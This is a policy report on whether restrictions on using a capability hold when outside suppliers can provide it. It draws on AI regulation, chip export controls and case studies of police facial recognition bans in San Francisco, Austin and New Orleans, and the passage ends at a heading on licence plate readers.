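# Can Restrictions on Using a Capability Hold When Others Can Supply It?

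## What is a use restriction, and what would it mean for one to hold?

A use restriction is a rule that limits what someone may do with a capability, but not who may make or sell it. Speed limits, for example, apply to drivers, but carmakers may still sell cars that can exceed them. A supply control instead limits who may make, sell, export or hold the capability. Governments sometimes apply both kinds of rule to the same technology.

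A use restriction binds particular people or bodies (the covered actors), but a covered actor may be able to get the capability, or what it produces, from somebody the restriction does not bind (an outside supplier). US cities that barred their police from using facial recognition ran into this problem, and it arises again with AI systems that several companies in several countries can build. Whether a use restriction can hold depends partly on the facts of each case and partly on the definition of "hold".

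### An example of each

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a clear example of a use restriction. It prohibits eight practices, and for seven of them the ban applies to sellers as well as users. For instance, a company may not put software that reads employees' emotions on the EU market, and an employer may not run it, except for medical or safety reasons. The eighth ban covers police use of systems that identify people live in public places, typically from their faces. This ban "only applies to their use", according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. So Article 5 stops police from scanning shoppers' faces for wanted people, outside some narrow exceptions, but does not stop anyone from selling the system.

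The US restriction on chip sales to China is an example of a supply control. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Chips are better suited to supply controls than most things in AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: training a large model takes physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it; governments can withhold advanced chips through export licences; and the number of calculations performed roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be.

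Supply controls leak as well. Chinese companies could rent time on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres without any chip entering China. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule against this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as stopping companies from getting round the existing limits through third countries. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for chips bound for five further countries, among them Malaysia and Singapore. Ansari argues more generally that export controls alone give a government no way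 to check who ends up using a chip, or for what. Leaky use restrictions should therefore be compared with supply controls that also leak.

The two kinds of rule can also work together. Under a plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, states would track chip production and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep running existing models. If someone built a catastrophically dangerous model, the monitors would also check what the chips were running for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons. That last step is a use restriction backed by a supply control, and the harder case is a use restriction without one.

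### Why lawmakers restrict use

Governments that restrict the use of a capability often have no power over its makers. A city council governs its own departments and cannot tell a software company in another state what to build. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), on face recognition, therefore binds only city departments. US states have wider powers but may lose some of them. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Under that wording, a state could still regulate how an employer uses a model.

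Politics has pushed in the same direction. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026, Associated Press), governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad state AI bills they considered too onerous for the industry. Legislators then proposed narrower bills, including some on how employers use AI. States are also considering what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, so the retreat from broad regulation is only partial.

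AI law distinguishes between developers and deployers. A developer is the person or company that makes an AI system. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses it, such as a bank that screens loan applications with a model it bought. Their duties can differ a good deal. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act's main requirement on misuse for deployers of high-risk systems is that they take appropriate measures to follow the system's instructions for use.

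An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run on their own computers. Rules that rely on the developer are harder to enforce for such models, because anyone who has the parameters can remove the developer's safeguards, often with very little computing power (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). After release, the user may be the only person a rule can still bind. This matters more when open-weight models are capable, and in late 2025 they were less than a year behind the leading closed models (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

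Lawmakers also hold back from supply controls when a capability has uses that people want to keep. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which nearly every measure that stops bad uses also hinders good ones. They judge a measure by multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuses relative to the total value of legitimate uses. The second, which they call targetedness, is how much the measure affects misuses relative to how much it affects other uses. The higher the product, the stronger the case for intervening. Limits on who can have a capability tend to score low on targetedness because they apply long before anyone knows what the holder will do with it.

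Anderljung and Hazell describe a case that shows the difficulty. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and made it reward them instead. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Banning the program would also have prevented its use in drug research. Banning only the search for toxins would allow that research, but everyone with a laptop and the public data would have to obey the ban. Anderljung and Hazell prefer something in between, a hosted service that filters out highly toxic compounds and logs who asked for what. They concede that determined people could train their own model, but think it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do harm.

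When a tool has little legitimate use, their argument favors restricting the capability itself. They would rather the capability behind an app such as DeepNude, which removed the clothes from photographs of people, did not exist at all. Use restrictions are also not always cheap. Ball complains that many demand paperwork before any harm has occurred, and so spread compliance costs to firms throughout the economy.

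### Four routes around a use restriction

A covered actor who obeys the letter of a rule may still benefit from the forbidden capability in at least four ways.

- It can ask a neighbouring body that the rule does not bind, such as the police force of the next county, to use the capability on its behalf.
- It can receive results that it never asked for, because a neighbour or partner sends them unprompted.
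- It can rely on a private body, such as a company or a charity, that runs the capability on its own account and passes on what it finds.
- It can move to another supplier or another country where the restriction does not apply.

People who study AI companies' own refusals worry about the last route. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that an AI provider can reject clients or particular requests and log what its users do, but users may turn to less scrupulous providers, including ones in adversary nations.

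On the other three routes, the covered actor doesn't have to use the tool, because it receives derived information such as a name, a score, or a ranked list. A ban that covers only the tool leaves those routes open. Some laws also cover the results, and these need a rule for results the actor receives without asking. A common-sense rule is a solicitation test, which lets a covered actor receive derived information only if it did not ask for it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors adopted a version of this test that also required the department to log what it received.

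### Three things "hold" can mean

People who say that a ban has held or failed may be judging whether the covered actors comply, whether everyone's total use of the capability falls, or whether the harm that prompted the rule falls.

A restriction can hold in one of these senses and fail in the others. Suppose a state forbids employers to run emotion-reading software on recorded job interviews, and every employer in the state obeys. The employers then send their recordings to a recruiting agency in another state, which runs the same software and returns a ranked list of candidates. The rule has held in the first sense, because the employers are complying with it. It has failed in the other two, because software still scores every interview that it scored before and the applicants are no better off.

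Total use can also fall without any fall in harm. Anderljung and Hazell treat the harm from misuse as the number of misuses multiplied by the average harm of each, and that average can change. If only half of the employers use the agency, the number of scored interviews drops by half. But if the agency's software wrongly rejects candidates at twice the rate of the employers' own software, just as many people are wrongly rejected as before. Harm can also fall without any fall in use, if the agency scores every interview but makes fewer errors than the employers did.

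Which sense of "holding" matters depends on the rule's purpose. A city may want its own officers to have no part in a practice it considers wrong, even if the county continues it, and compliance is enough for that purpose. But most restrictions also come with a promise to protect somebody, and compliance alone does not show that those people are protected. Compliance is the easiest of the three to check because covered actors file reports and answer to inspectors, while outside suppliers usually have no obligations to the regulator. Lohn adds that once AI models have spread widely, illegitimate use may become hard even to observe.

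### How much use does a rule remove?

A simple formula connects the first sense of "hold" to the second. It is this report's own arithmetic and comes from no published study:

fall in total use = coverage × compliance × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of all uses before the rule that came from the actors it covers. Compliance is the share of those actors' direct use that stops. Displacement is the share of the stopped uses that reappears through outside suppliers.

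In the job interview example, suppose that software scores 1,000 interviews a month. The law exempts small firms, so covered employers account for 600 of them (coverage 0.6). Most of these employers obey, and they stop scoring 540 of the 600 (compliance 0.9). If half of that scoring moves to the recruiting agency (displacement 0.5), the total falls by 270, or 27%. If only a tenth of it moves (displacement 0.1), the total falls by 486, or about 49%, though the inspector sees 90% compliance in both cases.

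Even with no displacement, coverage and compliance would limit the fall in use to 54%. Stricter policing of the covered actors may not be the best use of effort. In the 27% case, perfect compliance would increase the fall to only 30%, while cutting displacement from 0.5 to 0.4 would increase it to about 32%. The terms also affect one another. A law that included recruiting agencies would increase coverage and, because the agencies were the outside suppliers, reduce displacement. Displacement can also exceed 1, which means the ban increases total use. This can happen if the agency's service is cheaper or better than the software it replaces and employers have more interviews scored than before.

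Rules fail for different reasons. Fraud is illegal for everyone, so coverage is nearly complete and the main problem is compliance. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day while the police pursue each one separately, and concludes that developers must bear some of the burden of prevention. A rule that binds a few law-abiding public bodies has high compliance but low coverage, and there are many outside suppliers.

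The formula counts every use as equal, but displaced uses may differ from the ones they replace. Requests to another organisation take time, so covered actors may make them rarely and only for serious cases. A request may also leave a better record than a search at one's own desk. But the outside supplier may have weaker safeguards or poorer software, in which case each displaced use does more damage than the use it replaces.

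Suppose all the original uses were equally harmful, and let *h* be the average harm of a displaced use relative to an original one. Harm then falls by the fraction coverage × compliance × (1 − displacement × *h*). With displacement at 0.5, the benefit disappears once displaced uses are twice as harmful as the originals. With displacement at 0.1, they would have to be ten times as harmful. Averages like this make sense for job interviews or police searches, where there are many uses and each does limited damage. They are a poor guide when a single use could kill thousands of people, because a rule could stop 99% of uses and still fail to prevent that one.

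## Did city bans stop police from using facial recognition?

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Other cities followed, several in the months after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd in 2020. Officers in at least two of these cities then got colleagues elsewhere to run face searches for them. Fewer than twenty such cases are known, while one California department that was allowed to run face searches ran hundreds a year. So the bans probably prevented most of the searches that departments under a ban would otherwise have made. But the evidence for this is thin, and federal immigration authorities now plan to give local police a facial recognition app.

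### How a face search works

A detective starts with a probe image, a picture of somebody the police cannot name, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for the faces in a database, and returns a candidate list of the stored images with the highest similarity scores. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, calls this use "investigation" in its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). Verification instead gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a person matches their own enrolled photo.

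In an investigation, a person looks through the candidates, who may number in the dozens, and picks one or none. Experts told MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, that the result can depend on the quality of the probe image and the biases of the person choosing. The candidates also depend on the database. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to many US police forces, has billions of images copied from social media and other websites, so its candidates include people with no police record.

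Police treat the chosen name as a lead and then gather other evidence. In an Austin robbery case, a face search pointed police to a 20-year-old man, who says he is innocent. In court documents, prosecutors relied instead on his hand tattoo, which matched the robber's, and on a social media video in which he wore the same clothes as the robber. Because prosecutors do not offer the search as evidence, most places do not require them to tell the defendant about it. MacMillan found that investigators also rarely mention face searches in police reports, even where the searches are legal. Anyone enforcing a ban therefore has to find searches that case files seldom record.

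Cities wanted bans mainly because facial recognition makes mistakes. A 2019 federal study found it less accurate for people of color. By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had filed lawsuits saying that police wrongly arrested them after a face search.

### San Francisco

The San Francisco Police Department disclosed some of its own breaches of the city's ban. Its *SFPD Addendum to Annual Surveillance Report* (2023) lists four requests for face searches by two officers investigating three crimes. In May 2020, for example, an officer investigating a robbery asked an analyst at a fusion centre, an office through which police agencies pool intelligence, to run a face search on stills of the suspect. The officers also sought help with an aggravated assault and a stabbing, and one of them asked the police in neighbouring Daly City.

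MacMillan reported that none of these searches produced a match. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. Internal investigators examined every case, but the spokesman would not say whether the department disciplined anyone, and the city imposed no penalty.

The fusion centre had also supplied a result less directly. In September 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that police had circulated a bulletin with a camera image of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. Staff at the centre, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), ran a face search on the image and sent the police what they found. Police charged a suspect, but the department said it had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means.

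NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, told MacMillan that his analysts always send out a lead when they get a hit. He said he does not want to force anyone to violate their own policy, but with a potential murder suspect "we are not going to just sit on it". His position is reasonable, since the ban does not bind him, but it means that a San Francisco officer could get a face search done by sending out a bulletin and waiting. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of the city, says he saw evidence that police commonly did this, which let them deny having asked for a search. The police department's spokesman called that an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

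Outsiders have found it hard to check who is right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the department for its records on the gunfire case and its dealings with NCRIC. The department sent one document, an email to reporters. After EFF filed a formal complaint, the department produced 20 more pages, including the bulletin and emails from other agencies that had reviewed the image. It still could not find any agreement with NCRIC, although the police chief chaired NCRIC's executive board and two of his investigators worked there. The city's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that the department had broken state and local law.

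Under the city's solicitation test, the police must use their annual surveillance report to log any result they did not ask for. The San Francisco Police Department's list of annual reports includes one on facial recognition, the addendum for 2022, and none for 2023 or 2024. If Sena's analysts always forward their hits, either they had no hits on San Francisco suspects in those two years or the department did not log them, though the law required it to.

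Reports also disagree about how often the police broke the ban. The addendum counts four requests. MacMillan, apparently working from the same disclosure, counts at least five searches, which would fit if one request led to two searches. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the police admitted six violations and blamed most of them on two officers. "Most" leaves room for a case that involved neither officer, and the gunfire case may be the sixth, but this is a guess because Biometric Update does not list its six. Five has better support, and one case more or less makes no difference to how well the ban worked.

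### The Secure Justice lawsuit

Secure Justice, a non-profit that campaigns against government surveillance, thinks the true number is higher. Its director, Brian Hofer, helped draft the ordinance. The group obtained documents about the outside searches in June 2021, according to *Advocacy Group Sues San Francisco Over Allegedly Illegal Use of Facial Recognition* (Kennedy, 2024). The ordinance gives the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone may sue, according to *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (48 Hills, 2025). Secure Justice sent notices of the alleged violations and sued the city in July 2024.

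The suit alleges that police used neighbouring agencies' facial recognition more often than their annual reports disclose, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). Secure Justice wants a court order against further use, an audit of five years of prosecutions that relied on the technology, and a review of cases the searches may have tainted. Hofer argues in Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban* that the breaches cast doubt on every case the police have sent to prosecutors since mid-2019. That seems too strong given five known searches with no matches, but the worry would be fair if the bulletins worked as Boudin describes.

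A second claim in the suit concerns 42 surveillance technologies for which the police never got a use policy approved. They are tools of many kinds. The department's reply to Secure Justice, the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Administrative Code 19B.8 (a)- Allegation of 19B Violation* (2023), mentions phone data extraction tools and even the radio tags in staff access badges. Government Technology's *Lawsuit Says S.F. Police Violating Facial Recognition Ban* describes the 42 as "recognition technology programs", which could give the impression that they all search faces. The department blames the delay on the approval process. The city's technology committee had three full-time staff, and meeting the original deadline would have meant handling more than 180 impact reports and 180 policies from 32 departments in about six months. This is a fair defence of the delay in getting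 policies approved, but it does not address the face searches.

The case was still going in autumn 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In mid-2026, five years after Secure Justice found the documents, Hofer said in 48 Hills' *What happened to SF’s privacy culture?* that the group was "presently litigating" over the ban.

In September 2025 Matt Dorsey, a member of the Board of Supervisors, introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win cases under the ordinance. Dorsey calls the law an "onerous mess" and says that it rewards the advocates who wrote it for bringing baseless claims. He can point to an earlier suit, in which EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accused the police of misusing a business district's cameras during the 2020 protests and lost twice. EFF replies that residents cannot enforce the law without lawyers, and that many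 police will ignore a law that nobody enforces. The searches that the police disclosed partly support EFF's argument, since the department admitted that the searches broke the ban and the city imposed no penalty.

### Austin

Austin's council passed its ban in June 2020. To keep police from getting results through others, the resolution covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the technology itself, with an exception for imminent danger if the city manager approves. Officers still got around the ban through police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, who had a Clearview account and sent them the results of at least 13 face searches between May 2022 and January 2024.

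In at least six cases, Austin officers had explicitly asked for the search by email. In the other seven or more, MacMillan could not tell from the documents whether anyone had asked, though some later summaries describe all 13 as requests. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers passed his name on to colleagues. A detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said the robbery unit had recommended him.

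Some of the Austin searches worked, unlike San Francisco's. "That's him! Thank you very much," an Austin officer replied to one set of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man in them with aggravated assault. He was one of at least two men charged after searches that the city had forbidden its police to use. The Austin department said neither it nor the city had authorised the searches and that it had begun a review. The city said it had been unaware of the complaint about outsourced searches and that investigations were under way, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*.

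Clearview's own rules did not prevent this either. The company forbids police customers to share their accounts with other agencies, but its software made it easy to export results. In 2023 its chief executive told customers that Clearview would restrict exports, partly because sharing results with untrained people could lead to more mistakes. The Leander officer appears to have kept sharing results by pasting images into emails. The chief executive also had a commercial motive, since agencies that borrow searches don't have to buy their own access, but the worry about errors is plausible. Someone who receives a few photos by email can't see the other candidates or how good the match was unless the sender includes that information. A borrowed search may therefore be more likely to harm an innocent person than one the department runs itself, though nobody has measured the difference.

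### How many searches did the bans prevent?

When Pittsburgh's city council passed a ban in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess called the bill "window dressing" and said that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, over which it had no control. Pittsburgh's police say they do not use the technology. Burgess was right that police could go through other agencies, but a ban is only window dressing if they do so often, and 18 known cases in two large cities is not many.

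The true number is surely higher. San Francisco's five come from the department's admission, and Austin's 13 from emails that MacMillan obtained through records requests and confidential sources. An officer who phoned a friend in another force would appear in neither count. Borrowed searches are also harder to audit than a department's own. 48 Hills reports that in May 2026 a routine audit by San Francisco's police found nearly 300 improper searches of their licence plate database over the previous year. The police could find these because they monitor the system used for the searches. When Leander searches a face for Austin, any log of the search stays with Leander or Clearview.

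There is also no baseline, because MacMillan gives no count of searches from before either ban. San Francisco's police said in 2019 that they did not use facial recognition, according to Police Magazine. If that was true, the ban ended no existing use there, but it may have stopped the department from adopting the technology as other forces did. The right comparison is therefore with a department that remained free to use it.

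Police in Long Beach, California, ran more than 4,000 face searches between 2009 and 2020, or about 330 a year, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*. Austin has roughly twice as many residents, so at the same rate its police would have run more than 650 searches a year. Austin's police received 13 known results from Leander over 21 months, or seven to eight a year, which is about 1% of that estimate. The ban would have cut use by less than half only if Austin's officers had obtained more than 40 times as many outside searches as MacMillan found.

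That is a rough calculation from a single department, and Long Beach may not be typical. Biometric Update, summarising local reporting, says that most of the searches involved people at protests against police brutality and that none of the records had a criminal case number, so a large share may have taken place in 2020 alone. If three-quarters did, the other years would average about 90 searches, and Austin's equivalent would be a little under 200 a year, still about 25 times the known number of borrowed searches. The conclusion that the ban removed most use would hold even if many borrowed searches went uncounted, though there is a limit to how many.

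Displacement, the term in the first section's formula, looks low. If police would have run several hundred searches a year and at most a few dozen moved to other agencies, displacement was below 10%. One likely reason is that asking another agency took effort. An Austin detective had to know whom to ask, write to a stranger, wait for a reply, and leave a written record of breaking a city rule. Few people would do that out of idle curiosity about a face in a crowd, whereas an officer with the software on their own desk can search on a whim. The known requests in San Francisco all concerned violent crimes.

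A city's ban binds only its own departments. County, state and federal investigators also work in the city, and the ban doesn't stop them from running facial recognition searches. The figures for Austin don't include those searches, so total police use of facial recognition in the city could have fallen much less than use by the city's own police.

### The bans in late 2026

The number of bans has roughly levelled off. Biometric Update counted 17 full or partial bans on city and county use in spring 2022. According to the Security Industry Association, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use by May 2024. In December 2025 the association counted 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with laws on facial recognition, but some of these laws only set conditions, so the number of outright local bans is probably a little lower than 23.

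Some governments have moved to loosen their restrictions. By May 2022, New Orleans was debating whether to repeal its ban, and Virginia's governor and legislators were working on a bill to undo that state's partial ban. San Francisco voters loosened their city's law in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot, with about 63% of the vote. It lets the police buy a new surveillance technology and use it for up to a year before they seek approval, and lets them install cameras and fly drones with less oversight.

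San Francisco's facial recognition ban seems to have survived the measure, although Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco* presented the measure as deregulating the technology. In October 2025, 48 Hills still described the law as banning facial recognition, and Secure Justice is suing under it. The supervision around the ban did weaken. Sturm (2026), in *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It*, connects the city's change of direction to the growth of government intelligence gathering since the September 2001 attacks.

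Milwaukee police stopped using facial recognition in February 2026, after residents had spoken against it at public meetings. But *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* (Blake, 2026) reports that prosecutors are still pursuing cases in which the police used it before then. It is unclear whether the defendants and their lawyers always knew that the police had used it.

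The largest new source of face searches is the federal government. In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* (Cox, 2026) revealed a plan by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to give local police a phone app called the ICE Task Force Module. The app compares a photo of a person's face with more than 250 million government records, including visa files and records used to check international travellers at airports. It then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. The government keeps every photo for 15 years, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

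The likely users are local officers whom ICE has authorised to arrest immigrants during their ordinary duties. About 1,300 police agencies take part in that programme. A federal privacy document lists the app's launch date as September 2025, so some of these officers may already be scanning faces. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, declined to explain how officers use the app, but says that its methods are constitutional and that local partners need such tools. Nate Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that the system is known to produce false matches and that local police have no training in immigration decisions. The department concedes in its own document that officers may photograph US citizens.

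The app removes most of the effort that seems to have kept borrowed searches rare. Austin's detectives had to find a willing officer in Leander and wait for an email, but the app returns results immediately, and the agency that supplies it wants local police to use it. If each of the 1,300 agencies scanned one face a month, they would run 15,600 scans a year.

It is unclear how far the app undermines the existing bans. Michigan Public does not name any participating agency in a city with a ban. A city that opposes the technology can try to keep its own police out of the programme, but it usually cannot do the same for the county sheriff. If the sheriff joins, deputies may scan faces on streets where the city's own officers are banned from doing so.

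## What happens when a private body or shared network supplies the banned capability?

Police in San Francisco and Austin rarely had other agencies run face searches for them, probably because an officer had to find a willing colleague and ask. A private supplier can remove that effort. In New Orleans, a non-profit sent face matches to officers' phones for about two years, although city law did not let police use live facial recognition. Police forces across the country search each other's licence plate cameras through one company's database, sometimes for purposes that the cameras' owners are legally barred from assisting. Government agencies also buy location data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

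### The New Orleans ban and its replacement

New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In November 2020 the city told the ACLU of Louisiana that the department "does not employ facial recognition software". Later that month The Lens, a local news site, revealed that the police had been getting face searches from the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. The city's statement was defensible only because other agencies ran the software. Emails the city later released showed detectives sending requests to the state through a formal procedure.

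The council banned the technology that December by six votes to one, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. The ban covered derived information as well as the software, so it should have ended the requests to the state. But it still let the city use evidence from facial recognition if no city official had produced it, asked for it or known about its production.

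The full ban lasted 19 months. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches in violent crime cases, as POLICE Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported. Under the conditions described in Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*, officers had to send a still image to the state's fusion centre, every search needed a double review, and the department had to report to the council each quarter. Police could not arrest anyone on a match alone, and live scanning remained illegal.

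Officers rarely used this legal route. A federal audit in 2023 found 19 requests and one confirmed match, and noted that slow processing and the low success rate had discouraged officers from using it.

### Project NOLA's alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It runs about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property, and about 200 of them can recognise faces. When police publicly announce that they want someone for a felony, Lagarde or a supervisor adds that person to a watch list, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*. The cameras compare passing faces with the list, and the system sends any possible match and its location to the police.

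City officers received these alerts through a phone app from early 2023 until April 2025. Officers downloaded the app and signed up individually, Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. They didn't have to file a request or get a supervisor's approval. At least 34 arrests followed alerts, Biometric Update reports, and the department told the council about none of them.

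With 34 arrests through the private route and one confirmed match through the legal one, the private route seems to have mattered far more. Police may even have used facial recognition more than before the ban (displacement above 1), but nobody has published a count of the searches they ran through the state before 2020. If use did increase, the ban may not have been the cause, since Lagarde says he added facial recognition so his staff could find people in a huge amount of video more quickly.

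### Did the police break the law?

Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, told Schirm (2025), a reporter for the television station WDSU, that the ordinance lets police use facial recognition if they neither requested it nor controlled the system. Lagarde sent the alerts unprompted, so Goyeneche thinks that "technically, no law was broken". Lagarde says the district attorney, the independent police monitor and the department's leaders all reviewed the programme and found nothing wrong.

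*New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that the district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Lagarde to a "Miss Johnson" who sees a crime from her window and calls the police. Williams had sponsored the 2020 ban as a council member. His comparison has some merit, since few people would want police to ignore a tip because of how the caller got it. But Lagarde's network watches 200 places at once for everyone on a wanted list, and officers install an app to receive its tips.

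Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana says that the ordinance allowed some facial recognition but not live facial recognition from a third party. *Project Dystopia*, Agaro's (2025) analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls the alerts a "clear violation". Agaro's reading seems better, because signing up for alerts looks a lot like a standing request. The 2020 exception also applied only if the city did not know the evidence was being produced, a condition missing from Goyeneche's account. If the council kept that condition in 2022, officers with the app could hardly meet it. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, also concluded that the alerts probably broke the ordinance.

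### Did the alerts solve crimes?

Project NOLA's cameras helped police in some cases. On 16 May 2025 ten men escaped from a New Orleans jail. The state police sent Project NOLA the men's details at 10:35 that morning, and within ten minutes its cameras had found two of them in the French Quarter, according to Axios. Police arrested one as a result. According to Lagarde, the cameras also made seven sightings of a woman wanted for sex trafficking while city police were not receiving alerts, and officers later caught her by other means.

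Schirm tested the system by walking through the French Quarter with Lagarde, who had put himself on the watch list. Cameras flagged Lagarde 74 times in 90 minutes. The test showed that the system can find a man whose face it has on file, but it did not measure how often the system mistakes a stranger for somebody on the list, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests.

Nobody outside Project NOLA can work out that error rate. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, points out in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* that no public logs give the number of matches, wrong matches or mistaken arrests. WDSU credits the system with at least 43 arrests in the first half of 2025. City police stopped receiving alerts in April, so other agencies may have made some of those arrests. Police might also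 have caught some of the same people without the system.

The ACLU's objection would stand even if the matches were accurate. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, the ACLU's Stanley (2026) writes that operators can enter a face and pull up every recording of that person from the past 30 days. They could use the recordings to reconstruct where the person went and whom they met. An ordinary face search, by contrast, identifies one suspect in one photograph.

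### Oversight without a contract

The city's rules bound the police department, which had no contract with Project NOLA, so the city had no agreed terms on who could go on the watch list, how accurate a match had to be, or who could inspect the system. Lagarde could set those terms himself. In July 2025 he told WDSU that "we only scan for people who have felony warrants". That December he gave a different account in Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*. The list then held about 250 people, including some he was tracking on his own initiative because they seemed to be involved in serious crime.

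Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who obtained thousands of pages of police records, told Stanley that when an arrested person looked like a gang member, Project NOLA's staff sometimes found the person's associates on social media and added their pictures too. Wollenweber also found shared passwords, and videos of suspects in online folders that anyone could open.

Public-records law does not cover Project NOLA's footage either, because the organisation is private. Lagarde says this protects the residents its cameras film, and that anyone who hosts a camera can unplug it if Project NOLA abuses their trust. That gives hosts some control, but it gives none to people walking past. Criminal defendants are also at a disadvantage, because officers almost never mentioned Project NOLA in their reports, according to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Criticizes New Orleans Police for Using Facial Recognition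 in Secret* (2025). The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, said that with a private operator "we don't have the tools" to hold people accountable.

When a council member asked the New Orleans Police Department for a full history of its facial recognition use, the department said it had no records. An undated draft of its policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would require a written agreement with any outside supplier and a log entry for every request.

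### The pause and the November emails

The Washington Post began asking for records about the alerts in February 2025. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, the department then stopped the alerts in the district that includes the French Quarter, and a few weeks later across the city. Kirkpatrick says she made her decision in April, a month before the newspaper published its story.

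The pause affected only the city's police. Louisiana State Police and federal agencies kept receiving alerts, and one state police unit patrols New Orleans. Kirkpatrick complained to the council of a "double standard", and she had a point, because people in the French Quarter were still walking past the same cameras and a match could still bring an officer from a different force.

Two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance to legalise live facial recognition for missing persons and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Project NOLA would have had to sign a contract and report on its watch lists, matches and accuracy, or lose its access to the police. The ordinance would also have let the city build its own system. It would have permitted much more surveillance than the 2022 ordinance, but given the council a way to see how police used the technology.

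After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the bill. His campaign cited a new state law and a need to study the bill's effects. The law, Act 399, makes it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration authorities, so a city that owned a face-tracking system might have had to share it. Lagarde argued that his private control was a safeguard, because he would refuse to search for immigrants. The ACLU of Louisiana replied that ICE could subpoena his data. The council neither authorised the arrangement nor clearly banned it, and in Whittington's words the city "defaulted to a private model".

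Emails that Wollenweber obtained suggest that the pause was also incomplete. Stanley reports that city officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025 and asking him to find them. On 5 November, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated" the detective's account. Wollenweber says the records show no order telling officers to stop using the system. When he filed complaints against officers who had sent photos, the department dismissed them, saying that a request was not a "use" of facial recognition.

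Stanley works for an organisation that campaigns against the programme, and he concedes that he has no proof of use after November, when Wollenweber's records end. But the emails are good evidence of what happened that month. Lagarde said in December that he was still sending city police "unsolicited" tips, which may well be true, but officers were also asking him for tips.

### A shared network of licence plate readers

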